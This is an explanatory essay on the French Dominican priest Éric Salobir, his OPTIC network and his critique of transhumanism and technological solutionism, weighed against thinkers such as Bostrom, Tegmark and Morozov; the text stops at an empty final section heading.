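# Father Éric Salobir on transhumanism and the belief that technology can solve everything

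## Who Éric Salobir is and what he criticises

Éric Salobir, born in 1970, is a French Dominican priest and a former banker. He founded OPTIC, a network that brings theologians, researchers and technology executives together to discuss the ethics of new technologies, and he advises the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, on the same questions. In a book, interviews and talks, he has criticised two ideas with a following in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, the hope of freeing human beings from their biological limits and eventually from death, and technological solutionism, the belief that every human problem has a technical solution. He still calls himself a technophile and spends much of his time with the people who build these technologies.

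### From the bank to the order

Salobir's mother taught sport and his father taught technology, and neither practised a religion. In *Dieu et la Silicon Valley* ("God and Silicon Valley"), Salobir (2020) recalls that he found Catholicism on his own at nine or ten, while wondering why there is something rather than nothing. As a teenager he rather neglected the Bible for science fiction. Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, in which a computer is torn between the mission and the crew, struck him as prophetic.

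According to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*, a biography from a United Nations programme on artificial intelligence, Salobir went from ISC Paris, a business school, to the economic section of the French embassy in Prague, and then to the bank Crédit Lyonnais, where he stayed three years. In Purpose Nation's *Father Eric Salobir, O.P.*, a podcast interview for a Christian audience, he said that his work in mergers and acquisitions was challenging and paid well, but that what mattered to him was his time with the scouts at weekends and in prayer groups at night. In 2000 he resigned in a day and entered the Dominican novitiate, the trial period before vows.

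His first work as a friar was in the media. While still a student he became chief editor of a Christian radio station, and in 2002, in Lille, he set up *Retraite dans la ville* ("Retreat in the city"), a website for Lent with a filmed homily every Sunday. According to Cassini's (2018) portrait in the newspaper *Le Monde*, *Frère Eric Salobir, le prêtre qui connecte le pape à la Silicon Valley*, the order later put him in charge of the website of a Catholic programme on French public television, and by 2018 he had served the Vatican for five years as a "consultor" (official adviser) on technology.

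The Conseil national du numérique (2021), which advises the French government on digital policy, renewed its membership on 11 February 2021, and its *Civilisation numérique* lists Salobir as a member. In July 2023 a presidential decree made him a knight of the Legion of Honour.

### OPTIC and the Human Technology Foundation

The Dominicans' official name is the Order of Preachers, and OPTIC stands for Order of Preachers for Technology, Innovation and Communication. In the book, Salobir says the order created OPTIC in 2012 because too few ethics committees and whistleblowers were keeping watch over technology, and hardly any of them worked where reason and faith meet.

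OPTIC brings together academics, company staff, regulators and charities to discuss one topic, and the group then writes a white paper or prepares a conference. *Deliver Us From A.I.?* (Heilweil, 2019), an article in *Fortune*, describes private consultations of up to three days under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. One project that year concerned insurance. Salobir worried that artificial intelligence would predict who is likely to fall ill, and that insurers would then charge those people more. OPTIC also helped organise the first hackathon at the Vatican, in March 2018, where about 120 students had 36 hours to devise digital projects on social inclusion, dialogue between religions, and migrants and refugees. At the start of the event, Salobir told Crux (2018), a news site on the Catholic Church, that his point was "to ask the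 right question" rather than to supply the right answer.

Sources disagree about how far OPTIC belongs to the Church. The book calls it independent of the Vatican. Crux reported that the order had founded it, under the patronage of the Holy See, but that by 2018 it acted independently under a religiously mixed group of lay people. The Partnership on AI's *OPTIC Technology Network* also calls it independent. Yet the Canadian Dominicans' *OPTIC, preaching at the digital frontier*, on dominicains.ca, places it under "the direct supervision of the Master of the Order", the head of the Dominicans worldwide. Such supervision is compatible with independence from the Vatican but hardly with independence from the Dominicans, so either the arrangement has changed over the years or "independent" has been used to mean different things for different audiences.

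The Human Technology Foundation is separate from OPTIC but has the same founder. AI for Good dates it to 2016 and describes it as an independent organisation that helps public and private decision-makers think about digital ethics. Its stated concerns are human rights and well-being, with no mention of religion. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Human Technology Foundation* gives 2012, the year OPTIC was founded. The council's description of the foundation (several thousand members, with a presence in Paris, Montreal, San Francisco, Rome and Geneva) also closely resembles the description of OPTIC in the International Dominican Foundation's *Order of Preachers for Technology, Informatics & Communication*. The earlier date probably belongs to the network the foundation grew out of. The two now seem to divide the work. OPTIC is openly Catholic, and its March 2022 agreement with a Dominican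 university in Rome commits it to Christian ethics and Catholic social teaching, according to the Angelicum's *Memorandum of Understanding signed with OPTIC*. The foundation addresses companies and governments in secular terms.

Salobir leads the foundation, remains an expert to the Holy See and is a commissioner of AI for Good. He was not among the 2025 members of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, a French advisory council on artificial intelligence and digital affairs. His most visible recent work has been in Rome. POLITICO's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026) reports that in 2024 he helped the French embassy to the Holy See launch a "French AI Observatory", a forum for closed-door exchanges between Vatican officials and technology companies. On 29 April 2026 he took a group including representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon to meet Pope Leo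 XIV briefly, and then to hours of talks at the embassy on protecting children. The pope's first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching, appeared the following month and dealt with artificial intelligence.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Transhumanism is a movement that aims to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. The book includes its largest ambitions, immortality and the fusion of human and machine, among the promises made about new technology. Salobir calls immortality a privilege reserved for the divine.

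An augmented human is someone whose abilities have been raised above the healthy human range by implants, drugs or genetic change. A brain implant that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor restores part of a lost ability, whereas a similar implant that gave a healthy person a better memory than anyone has naturally would be augmentation. Salobir welcomes the medical use, and on the podcast he spoke enthusiastically about artificial intelligence and biotechnology helping disabled people to recover.

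Life extension means research and business aimed at slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Salobir names Human Longevity Inc. and SENS among the companies in the field, and says that they have picked up the torch that Gilgamesh dropped. In the Mesopotamian story, King Gilgamesh is terrified by the death of his friend and sets out to find the secret of immortality. He comes away with a plant that prolongs life, but promptly loses it. Immortality is the transhumanist hope in its full form, while the plant corresponds to life extension. A person could want the plant, or a drug that added ten healthy years, without wanting to live for ever.

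Technological solutionism, a term the critic Evgeny Morozov popularised, is the belief that every human problem has a technical solution. It does not require any change to the human body. Salobir mocks one version of it, the legend that Silicon Valley has a magic formula, an "E = mc²" of invention, that would solve every problem for anyone who copied it and had a garage to work in.

A person can wish to abolish death without believing that technology can solve social problems, and the reverse is also true. A biologist working on a drug against ageing may think that loneliness and homelessness call for politics and for neighbours, while an entrepreneur who believes that the right app will end homelessness may accept dying at eighty-five. An argument against one position therefore does little against the other, so it matters which one Salobir is discussing in a given remark and whether he links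 the two himself. In 2018 he told *Le Monde* that technology can make us believe it will save us, but the connection with transhumanism was in Cassini's words, outside the quotation marks.

The singularity is the supposed moment when artificial intelligence becomes autonomous and surpasses human beings. Salobir mentions it in the book's introduction as a widespread fear today. He also points to a more ordinary failure, that people have not yet grasped the full significance of the internet they already have.

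### The Christian account of the human being

His objections rest on a Christian anthropology, which holds that a human being is a creature of body and soul, made in God's image and called to a relationship with God. The body is part of the person, not just equipment the person uses, and human worth does not depend on performance. Pope Leo XIV summarised this view when he presented his encyclical in May 2026, calling every person "a free and intelligent subject with a conscience, capable of seeking God", as quoted by the National Catholic Reporter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the encyclical urges people to embrace their limitations instead of single-mindedly trying to overcome them. Salobir told Purpose Nation that OPTIC welcomes people of any faith or none who want to put the human being at the centre of technology, but that its definition of the human being comes from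 Christian anthropology, including when it discusses transhumanism.

He contrasts this with reductionism, the view that physical or numerical terms can fully describe a human being, including consciousness and morality. On the podcast he flatly rejected it, saying that something qualitative in human beings cannot be translated into zeros and ones. He is less certain in the book, where he goes through the traits that people have proposed as uniquely human and finds each of them inadequate. Rabelais chose laughter, but a macaque has grinned in its own selfies. Others proposed language and tool use, but the parrot Alex had more than a hundred words and primates use tools. Salobir still believes in a break between humans and other mammals, but admits that there is no agreement today on what it consists of.

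### The Dominican claim to a say in science

Salobir presents his work as continuing an old tradition. Thomas Aquinas, the Dominican who became the leading theologian of the medieval Church, built on the work of Aristotle, a pagan. His fellow friar Albert the Great wrote that someone who studies nature should ask what it can do through its own causes, not how God uses it for miracles. Salobir also tells the story of Alessandro della Spina, a friar who died in 1313. When the inventor of spectacles kept his method secret, della Spina worked out how to make them and taught everyone.

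The closest precedent is Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican who published an article in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 about cybernetics, the new study of control and communication in machines and living things. Dubarle foresaw a device that could compile a bibliography on any question from all the world's libraries. He was more worried about machines for governing, which would apply statistics to human behaviour. He feared a single world city in which the masses could be made statistically happy only through deliberate injustice. Salobir calls Dubarle an illustrious predecessor and shares both his curiosity about the machine and his alarm about its use on people.

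Salobir also acknowledges a less favourable side of this tradition in the book. He lists Giordano Bruno, another Dominican, among the churchmen who advanced science. The Roman Inquisition had Bruno burned at the stake. The same chapter recalls the condemnation of Galileo in 1633. The order's eight centuries of interest in science explain why a Dominican expects to be listened to in Silicon Valley, but they lend no particular support to what he says about death or augmentation, which he has to justify separately.

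### What he has said, and where

The fullest source is the book *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, which Salobir wrote with the collaboration of Sven Ortoli. Bergeret (2022) dates it to March 2020 in reading notes of the same title. Salobir writes in the first person because his publisher persuaded him to, and says that he represents only himself, although most of his convictions took shape in conversation with members of OPTIC. The book is therefore evidence of his own thinking, not of the order's or the Vatican's position. The first 64 pages, which the publisher offers free, cover his life, the Church's quarrels with science and his discovery of California; the chapters on medicine, immortality and the singularity come later. The book's dates need care because it places the Vatican hackathon in February 2018, while both *Crux* and *Le Monde* had reporters there on 9 March.

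Cassini's portrait of 9 July 2018 quotes Salobir alongside friends and colleagues, some of whom speak more sharply than he does. The statement that transhumanism is a religion, for example, comes from the researcher Laurence Devillers. The podcast is undated but probably dates from 2018, because Salobir speaks of the hackathon as recent and says what he would like to see at the next one. He talks there at length, unscripted and in English, to a host who shares his faith and seldom presses him. The *Fortune* article of 24 November 2019 is mostly about how OPTIC works and has little on transhumanism.

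All four predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, so his remarks in them about artificial intelligence concern earlier systems. POLITICO's 2026 report describes the meetings he arranges but does not quote him.

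## His objections to defeating death and augmenting the human being

Salobir argues against transhumanism through asides and quotations from others in the opening chapters of his book, and through quick answers on the podcast, so readers have to supply most of the steps. His remarks contain three arguments, about death, the place of human beings between animals and angels, and what numbers leave out. These arguments are stronger against the boldest transhumanist hopes than against anything a doctor is likely to prescribe.

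### Gilgamesh's successors

Early in *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, Salobir compares Silicon Valley with Uruk, the city where writing began some 5,200 years ago and whose walls legend credits to Gilgamesh. He writes that each transformed whole societies from one small place. His list of Gilgamesh's successors includes SENS, Human Longevity Inc., Nectome and Ambrosia. He does not say there what the four offered, which matters because only one of them offered anything close to immortality.

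Nectome, a start-up, proposed to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers with chemicals, in the hope that someone would one day recover their memories. The procedure would kill the customer. *MIT Technology Review* reported the plan in March 2018, and within weeks the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its Media Lab's research contract with the company, but Nectome continued its work. Ambrosia charged $8,000 for a litre of blood plasma from young donors. In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that such infusions had no proven benefit against ageing and carried risks. Ambrosia stopped treating patients, a year before Salobir's book listed it among Gilgamesh's successors.

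SENS, a research charity, funded laboratory work on repairing the damage that builds up in ageing tissue. It parted with its best-known founder, Aubrey de Grey, in 2021 and merged with another longevity charity in 2024. Human Longevity Inc., co-founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, sold genome sequencing and full-body scans for as much as $25,000. Venter left in 2018, and the company lost most of its value and was left selling expensive check-ups. None of the four has shown that it can lengthen a human life. That is a good reason to distrust their sales talk, but the failure of a plasma clinic is little evidence about whether ageing is treatable.

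Salobir's objection in principle, which he states in half a sentence, is that immortality is reserved for the divine. The full argument would be that immortality belongs to God and human beings are not God, so anyone who tries to make human beings immortal is claiming something they have no right to. In one Babylonian tablet of the Gilgamesh story, a tavern-keeper similarly tells the king that when the gods made humankind, they gave it death and kept life for themselves.

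Immortality could be "reserved" for a god in two senses. If only a god *can* be immortal, the longevity firms will fail and nobody needs to object to them. If human beings could become immortal but *ought* not to, the argument needs a reason, and the reason offered is religious. Salobir knows that such a reason means little to much of his audience. On the Purpose Nation podcast, in about 2018, he said that he could not tell people to do something because God says so, since they would only answer "so what?" In the book he imagines a reader objecting that all this is easy for a Christian, who at least has some indication of what follows death. He answers that he means the sacred in this world, not the next. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the remark about immortality unsupported.

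The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written the best-known attack on this way of thinking about death. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon that stands for ageing demands ten thousand people a day to eat. Since nobody can kill it, people organise the deliveries efficiently and persuade themselves that being eaten is part of being human, while holy men promise the victims another life without dragons. When engineers finally build a missile that works, the king realises that they could have started years earlier. Bostrom thinks that people accepted ageing when they could do nothing about it, and that the same consolations now cause deaths by slowing research. He wants more years of health and sees no point in more years of decrepitude.

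Part of this criticism does not apply to Salobir, who wants medicine to cure as much disease as it can. But if it is good to cure cancer, then heart disease, then dementia, he has to explain at which cure doctors should stop. The most plausible answer is that they need not stop at all, because a person with none of these diseases is still mortal and can still die in an accident. The argument would then apply only to people who want never to die, and not to the cures or the SENS laboratory.

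A secular argument against them would suit Salobir's audience better. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams considered a woman who has lived for 342 years and is so bored that she has become indifferent. He concluded that an endless life would outlast the desires that make it worth continuing. Many philosophers disagree, but people can debate his argument without first settling whether God exists.

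### Neither angel nor beast

The second argument starts from Salobir's failed search for a trait that only human beings have. Emotion does no better than laughter, language or tools. Anyone who lives with a cat or a dog can see what it feels, he writes, and he is dumbfounded that the philosopher Malebranche could take his own dog for an unfeeling machine and beat it. He affirms a "discontinuity" all the same, and at this point he turns to Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious thinker, who wrote that man is neither angel nor beast, and that whoever tries to act the angel acts the beast. (In French, *faire la bête* also means to play the fool.)

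Salobir quotes the line right after his remarks on immortality and doesn't explain it. The argument would be that human beings stand between animals and angels and live well only if they keep both sides of themselves in mind. The immortal, ever-youthful being that transhumanists promise is a kind of angel, and Bergeret also reads the image this way in his notes on the book. On this reading, people who take that being as their model will lose sight of the animal in themselves and end up worse than they began.

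Pascal was warning against self-deception, though, and a transhumanist need not be deceived about anything. A woman who takes a drug against ageing knows that she is an animal with a body, dislikes some of what follows from that, and is trying to change it.

The warning is more convincing as an objection to contempt for the frail, in oneself or in others. The theologian Rodrigues develops that worry in *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme* (2019). He argues that accepting our own limits is what allows us to be glad other people exist and to take responsibility for them, whereas transhumanism treats the other person as a means to self-improvement. This may be true of some transhumanists, but it is a claim about how people behave, and it would need evidence that those who augment themselves care less for their neighbours.

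Salobir only hints at what the discontinuity is. He writes that the desire for truth makes human beings great, and that they can work out an ethics that covers animals, plants and even machines. Elsewhere he calls man an animal that invents languages and machines, some twenty pages after rejecting language and tools as criteria. The most promising hint is a story from Augustine, who at sixteen stole a heap of pears he had no wish to eat and threw them to the pigs. For Augustine, doing wrong purely for the sake of it proved that we are free. Bergeret cites a later page of the book for the related idea that people who blindly hand their decisions to a machine give up their responsibility and with it their humanity.

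Salobir's nearest thing to a criterion for being human is freedom, together with responsibility for one's actions. This excludes animals, but it also excludes newborns and people with advanced dementia, even though his own tradition insists that human worth does not depend on performance. A person with a brain implant can steal and repent as well as anyone, so the criterion does not exclude cyborgs.

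He could stop looking for a trait that sets human beings apart. On the Christian account, God's call to a relationship with him makes them distinct, and would do so even if another animal had all their abilities. This position is coherent, and he probably holds it, but it makes the discontinuity a matter of faith.

### Tegmark, Ito and "a little something"

Salobir's third argument comes from a panel on transhumanism at MIT, where he appeared with Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes about artificial intelligence. Salobir recalls the exchange on the podcast, but it is the host who describes Tegmark's position, which is that people should give up "carbon based chauvinism" because an artificial intelligence could be a form of life just as animals and humans are. Tegmark argues in *Life 3.0* (2017) that computation depends on the pattern in which matter processes information, not on the kind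 of matter. He thinks the same holds for consciousness, which would make preferring carbon to silicon a prejudice.

Salobir gave a friendly answer on the podcast, calling Tegmark very smart and the phrase pretty funny. He granted that a scientist, though not a believer, might think it possible "on the paper" to copy life or create new forms of it. But he said that trying to reduce quality to quantity does not work, because "a little something" is always left over, "and you don't know what it is". In his view, this distinguishes a human being from an animal or a machine, and insisting on the difference is just a matter of opening one's eyes.

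As it stands, this argument names a gap between humans and machines but doesn't show that it is permanent. Computers can now do much that nobody could put into zeros and ones in 2018, such as hold a fluent conversation. And nobody can check that a machine lacks the little something without knowing what it is.

Philosophers have made a better case for the same intuition. Frank Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she does, a complete physical description leaves out the felt quality of experience, which is close to Salobir's point about quality and quantity.

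Felt experience still cannot separate humans from animals, because dogs, as Salobir says himself, have feelings too. It does not clearly exclude machines either. David Chalmers, perhaps the best-known critic of reductionism about consciousness, has argued that a silicon system organised in the same way as a brain would also be conscious, so one can reject reductionism and still agree with Tegmark about carbon.

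Salobir also appeals to Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, as someone fighting reductionism from inside technology. Ito's manifesto "Resisting Reduction" (2017) attacks the belief that enough computing power could model living systems and societies and then optimise them. Its argument is about complexity and does not support a special status for human beings. The Media Lab also had the contract with Nectome, so not everyone there shared Ito's resistance to reduction. Still, his example shows that the dispute is not simply between believers and scientists, which is mainly why Salobir uses it.

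### Christ in place of a fixed human nature

Salobir seems to reject the idea that human beings have a fixed nature. Many objections to enhancement assume such a nature and hold that departing from it is wrong. According to Bergeret, on pages 287 and 288 he proposes "a biblical approach" marked by a "superabundance of good", and an ethics of virtues headed by faith, hope and charity. He wants people to follow "Christ, from creation to redemption", rather than "a human nature, whatever it may be". Bergeret's notes mix summary with comment, but these phrases are quotations with page numbers. They concern how to secure the full humanity of the things people create, so applying them to people who remake themselves requires a small further inference.

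The step would spare Salobir the weak argument that altering human beings is wrong in itself. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), Bostrom points out that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, that technology and society have already shaped what we are, and that a hunter-gatherer might find us posthuman. Salobir can agree with all of this. He devotes a chapter to technology as a lift that has carried humanity upwards since *Homo erectus* first made hand-axes, and he writes that the internet is changing what it is to be human. If the human story runs from creation to redemption, human beings are unfinished, and whether it is wrong to alter them depends on where the alteration leads.

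Rodrigues makes a Christian argument for the opposite view. He writes that freedom means acting according to a meaning inscribed in an essence, and that human beings do not give themselves that essence. The two men differ partly in emphasis, since Rodrigues also holds that God made humans to be creators themselves and takes Christ as the model for every creature. Salobir himself is not consistent. On the podcast, perhaps two years before the book, he said that one must speak up whenever a technology fails to respect human dignity "or the human nature". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been using a familiar phrase.

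The most awkward opponents of this view are Christians who support transhumanism. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association, a network based in the United States, affirm that God's mission includes the renewal of humanity, and that Christ calls people to work against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". They can point to the Gospels, in which Jesus heals the sick and raises Lazarus, and ask why fighting death would fail the test of following Christ.

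The traditional reply is that Christ went through death instead of avoiding it, and that resurrection is a gift nobody can manufacture. This is a good reason for Christians not to expect salvation from technology, but it doesn't justify refusing medicine.

### An implant, a pill and an upload

Salobir's three arguments do not apply to a brain implant that restores a paralysed man's movement. They also do not apply if a healthy man gets the same implant to control machines by thought. He is not seeking immortality or denying that he has a body, and he need not believe that numbers capture everything about him.

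On the podcast, Salobir draws no line between healing and enhancement. He says a brain implant is not neutral in the way people once imagined tools to be. A hammer has very little intention behind it, but more complex devices have more purposes built into them, so he thinks society should talk to the developers before a device is finished. He proposes respect for human dignity as a test but admits that dignity means different things to different people. Under his ethics of virtues, the judgment would presumably depend on motive. A surgeon who wants steadier hands for her patients would be judged more favorably than a trader who wants to beat his colleagues, even if both had the same implant. This is a reasonable way to judge people, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding whether to approve the implant.

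A drug that slows ageing is harder to classify. Slowing ageing looks like enhancement because ageing is part of normal health, but such a drug would also prevent much disease. Dario Amodei, who runs the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, argued in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, and that human lifespans might double to about 150 years. He noted that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century and that some drugs already lengthen the lives of rats.

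A person of 150 is still mortal, and someone who takes "a biblical approach" can hardly object to that age when Methuselah lives to 969 in Genesis. But Amodei also suggests that people who reached 150 might survive until later advances and so live as long as they wanted, though he allows that biology may not permit it. The same pill therefore serves both the hope of living to 150 and the hope of living indefinitely, and Salobir's argument about immortality applies only to the second.

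Salobir's objections are strongest against mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer. Bergeret lists it among the subjects of the book's later chapters, where Salobir sorts promises into the certain, the probable, the plausible, the unlikely and the impossible, but does not say which label uploading receives. Salobir's statements elsewhere suggest that he would call it unlikely or impossible. If something in a person cannot be put into zeros and ones, the copy will lack it. An upload also comes closest to Pascal's would-be angel, a mind that has got rid of its animal half. Rodrigues asks whether eliminating the body would not simply eliminate the human being. These objections will not persuade someone who shares Tegmark's view of consciousness, and the disagreement is then again about the little something that Salobir could not name.

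### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Church has since addressed the subject with more authority than Salobir claims for himself. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope signed his letter on safeguarding the human person on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour, and it came out ten days later. Leo XIV wants to "disarm" artificial intelligence, meaning that people should stop it from dominating humanity and free it from monopoly control. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* places the letter in a recent series of Catholic warnings about transhumanism and posthumanism, the idea that something else should succeed the human being.

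Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, criticises Pope Leo's answer to the question of what it means to be human in the age of artificial intelligence. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Delio, 2026), she complains that his answer amounts to "remain", which she thinks is too small for the tradition he invokes. She draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution was still under way and would find its completion in Christ.

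Salobir's remarks on immortality predate the encyclical by six years and fit Leo's call to embrace human limits. Salobir's theology may be closer to Delio's. He describes himself as a reader of Teilhard and opens his book with a passage in which Teilhard urges people to shake off their old prejudices and build the Earth.

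## His case against the belief that technology will save us

In July 2018 Salobir told *Le Monde* that technology can plunge people into a kind of hubris by making them believe it will save them. "It's the new golden calf!" he said. Cassini took this as a reference to transhumanism, but Salobir's own words apply to any technology that people expect to save them. He is milder in *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, where he writes that nobody could complain about Google running a laboratory to solve humanity's biggest problems, but that the idea that technology will save the world is "at the very least limited".

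### Error and idolatry

In the Book of Exodus, Moses leads the Israelites out of slavery in Egypt and climbs Mount Sinai to receive God's law. He stays away for forty days, and the people lose patience and ask his brother Aaron for gods who will lead them. Aaron melts down their gold earrings and makes a calf, and they credit it with bringing them out of Egypt. Moses comes back, smashes the tablets of the law and grinds the calf to powder. Aaron's excuse is that he threw the gold into the fire, "and out came this calf".

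Overrating a technology is an error that the product's failure will usually correct. Idolatry concerns where people put their trust. In the story of the golden calf, the Israelites treat an object they have just made as the power that saved them, and Aaron talks as if nobody had made it. They would be just as much at fault if the calf had turned out to be useful. Salobir's accusation could therefore hold even if a machine did everything its makers promised, provided people had stopped deciding for themselves what to do with it. Bergeret understands the golden calf in the book in much this way, as an image of intellectual laziness in which people rely on the idol to avoid the effort of thinking and taking charge of their own future.

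The stronger charge, idolatry, is harder to prove because it depends on what people think, not on whether the product works. Salobir doesn't always press it. In the same *Le Monde* article he refuses to demonise anyone and says that people do wrong because of "an incomplete vision of technology", which sounds much more like error than idolatry.

### No invisible hand

Salobir thinks that few people still expect progress to produce a better society, as many Europeans did in the late nineteenth century, but that many consider it unstoppable and see no point in regulating it. He answers that people choose what to develop, and that neither an "invisible hand" nor a god indifferent to human beings drives technology. For example, a company with billions to spend on research can use balloons to bring the internet to remote regions, or make glasses that let showroom visitors see the same car in another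 colour.

A single engineer or company may not be able to change the overall direction of technology. A company that holds back may lose to a competitor. Salobir partly admits this when he compares technology to a lift that has no emergency stop and carries along even those who refuse to get in. If the comparison is right, the good intentions of one engineer or company will achieve little, and people will have to decide on its direction together.

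He also writes that pious wishes, promises, Earth summits, a refuge on Mars or a "new technology" will not save us unless people confront a crisis of civilisation. He traces this crisis to the weakening of what people hold sacred in common, at a time when they are making the planet unliveable. Salobir still expects the digital revolution to do more to rescue humanity than to sink it, provided that people do not merely submit to it, so he is denying only that technology is enough. Since he includes Earth summits in the list, he evidently thinks that diplomacy is not enough either.

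The argument about responsibility comes from later chapters, which Bergeret summarises. A long chain of experts, rapporteurs, journalists and politicians separates a town from the people in Paris or Brussels who make decisions about it, and each of them condenses the statistics further. Artificial intelligence can turn those statistics directly into a decision. If officials treat the result as final instead of as advice, the system becomes what Salobir calls a "factory of irresponsibility". In the extreme case, people build a machine as a god and then obey it. That wording may be Bergeret's, but Salobir also makes the religious comparison when he writes that we have gone from "a monotheism of progress to a polytheism of new technologies".

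An official who obeys a program is still responsible for obeying it. The program only makes it easier to pretend otherwise, as Aaron did. Naming in advance the person who will answer for each decision therefore seems a more practical remedy than abstaining from such systems.

### Politics and the sacred

Salobir's remedy is to put politics back at the heart of technology, in a form that is neither a libertarian Californian utopia nor a Chinese dystopia. One case he describes fits this remedy, though he does not present it as an example. Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce, campaigned for a tax on companies with revenues above $50 million a year, including his own, to house San Francisco's 7,500 homeless people. Voters approved the tax in November 2018. In 2024 the city still counted more than 8,000 homeless people, so political action is not guaranteed to work either.

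Salobir says good politics also requires a shared sense of the sacred. He defines the sacred as what a society believes it must preserve, whatever the sacrifice, and his examples are mostly secular: the freedom to think, criticise and caricature, the legal equality of all human beings, the fight against slavery, and respect for nature. He compares it to the nitrogen in the air, which seems inert but keeps the oxygen from becoming explosive. He also describes a private form, which he has felt while looking at the Milky Way and watching Cristiano Ronaldo score with an overhead kick against Juventus. He thinks the private form has grown at the expense of the shared one, and says he notices this especially in Silicon Valley.

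The idea of the sacred is useful here, because a society that held nothing sacred would have no reason to refuse a profitable technology. But politics depends on compromise, and people do not compromise over what they hold sacred. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) put hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Among those who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Salobir's own examples can also collide, since a caricature that one citizen would defend whatever the consequences may mock what another holds sacred. His remedy depends on moral consensus, but he conceded on the Purpose Nation podcast that our societies have none about which values to put into machines.

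### The poor of Santa Clara County

His evidence that technology is not enough comes from Silicon Valley. He cites a 2018 study, Insight Center's *The Cost of Being Californian*, which found that 28% of households in Santa Clara County had less than they needed to manage without help. The study bases the amount needed on a "bare bones" budget that varies with the county and the type of family. It came to $107,000 a year for two adults with two children, and would be much less for a person living alone.

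The Insight Center estimated that more than a third of California households could not cover their basic needs, so Santa Clara County was doing better than the state despite its rents. An interview in Capital & Main, a Californian news outlet, similarly gives about 25% for the Bay Area and 38% for Los Angeles County. These figures cannot show that the technology industry makes people nearby poorer. They may even understate hardship in the Bay Area, because people who could no longer afford to live there may have left and are no longer counted.

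They contradict the idea that invention on this scale will by itself bring prosperity to everyone who lives nearby. Later figures are similar. United Way Bay Area's *The Real Cost Measure in California 2023* (2023) found that 25% of the county's households were below a similar threshold, and that 98% of those households included a working adult. Joint Venture Silicon Valley's *Silicon Valley Index* for 2026 reports that more than 25% of working-age households across a somewhat larger area cannot meet basic needs without help. The measures differ too much to show a trend. But the region has plenty of money, and the same index reports that the richest tenth of households hold 75% of its liquid wealth and the bottom half less than 1%.

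Salobir's main source is Telos' *The dark side of the Californian dream*, an article by Fred Turner, who teaches at Stanford and writes about the history of Silicon Valley's ideas. Turner says a walk around his neighbourhood is enough to see that start-up culture has done nothing to ease racial and economic divisions. He traces the industry's distrust of politics to the young Americans who founded communes in the 1960s and hoped that a shared consciousness would replace government. *Don't Be Evil* (Turner, 2017) describes how, without explicit rules for sharing out resources, charismatic men took over and many communes became authoritarian. Salobir accepts the criticism but thinks it needs tempering, and points to Wikipedia, the Mozilla foundation and the many companies that support charities.

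He also found in the article that Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, called technology an "incredible alternative to politics" at a libertarian conference in 2010. (The book runs two separate remarks by Thiel together as one.) Silk Road, an online market where people bought drugs with bitcoin, was an extreme attempt to live by this idea. According to American Affairs, its founder Ross Ulbricht trusted competition, without any state, to stop such organisations from robbing or even killing their users. A court sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and a presidential pardon freed him ten years later. Thiel still took part in politics, speaking at the Republican convention in 2016 and later paying for much of J. D. Vance's Senate campaign.

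Housing is the clearest example of how a political problem can persist despite abundant engineering talent. The median single-family home in Silicon Valley cost $1.98 million in 2025, according to Joint Venture Silicon Valley. Builders have known how to put up blocks of flats for more than a century, but they often can't get permission. In 2022 Jerusalem Demsas reported in *The Atlantic* that the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published an essay called "It's Time to Build", and his wife had written to their town, Atherton, to oppose plans for multifamily housing.

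### Two ideas at the Vatican

At the hackathon of March 2018, Salobir saw both good and bad technical solutions. One proposal was to use facial recognition to help migrants find relatives they had been separated from. The pope's specialist on refugees pointed out that persecutors could use the same system to find their victims, and Salobir calls the proposal a false good idea. Another proposal, which the jury thought excellent, was software that would record migrants' odd jobs and small earnings so that they could prove to a landlord that they could pay the rent.

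It took someone who knew what refugees run from to spot the problem with the first project, because nothing in the code would have revealed it. This is good evidence for Salobir's view that engineers should talk to other people before they build. But the objection has little to do with religion, since any experienced aid worker could have raised it.

The jury may have been too easy on the second project. A record of earnings is also sensitive, and the police or a former employer might want it. If landlords came to expect one, migrants without a record would be worse off than before. Where flats are scarce, the software helps one family get ahead of another without adding any homes. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov complained that solutionism recasts complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers, and a 36-hour competition on migration encourages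 people to do this.

Salobir told the podcast that his favourite was a platform on which residents pay into a fund for homeless people to do small jobs, such as cleaning up an ugly park. He liked it because it gives them an income and makes them known and useful in the neighbourhood. The platform would not house them, but it relies on the neighbours as much as on the software.

### Andreessen's reply

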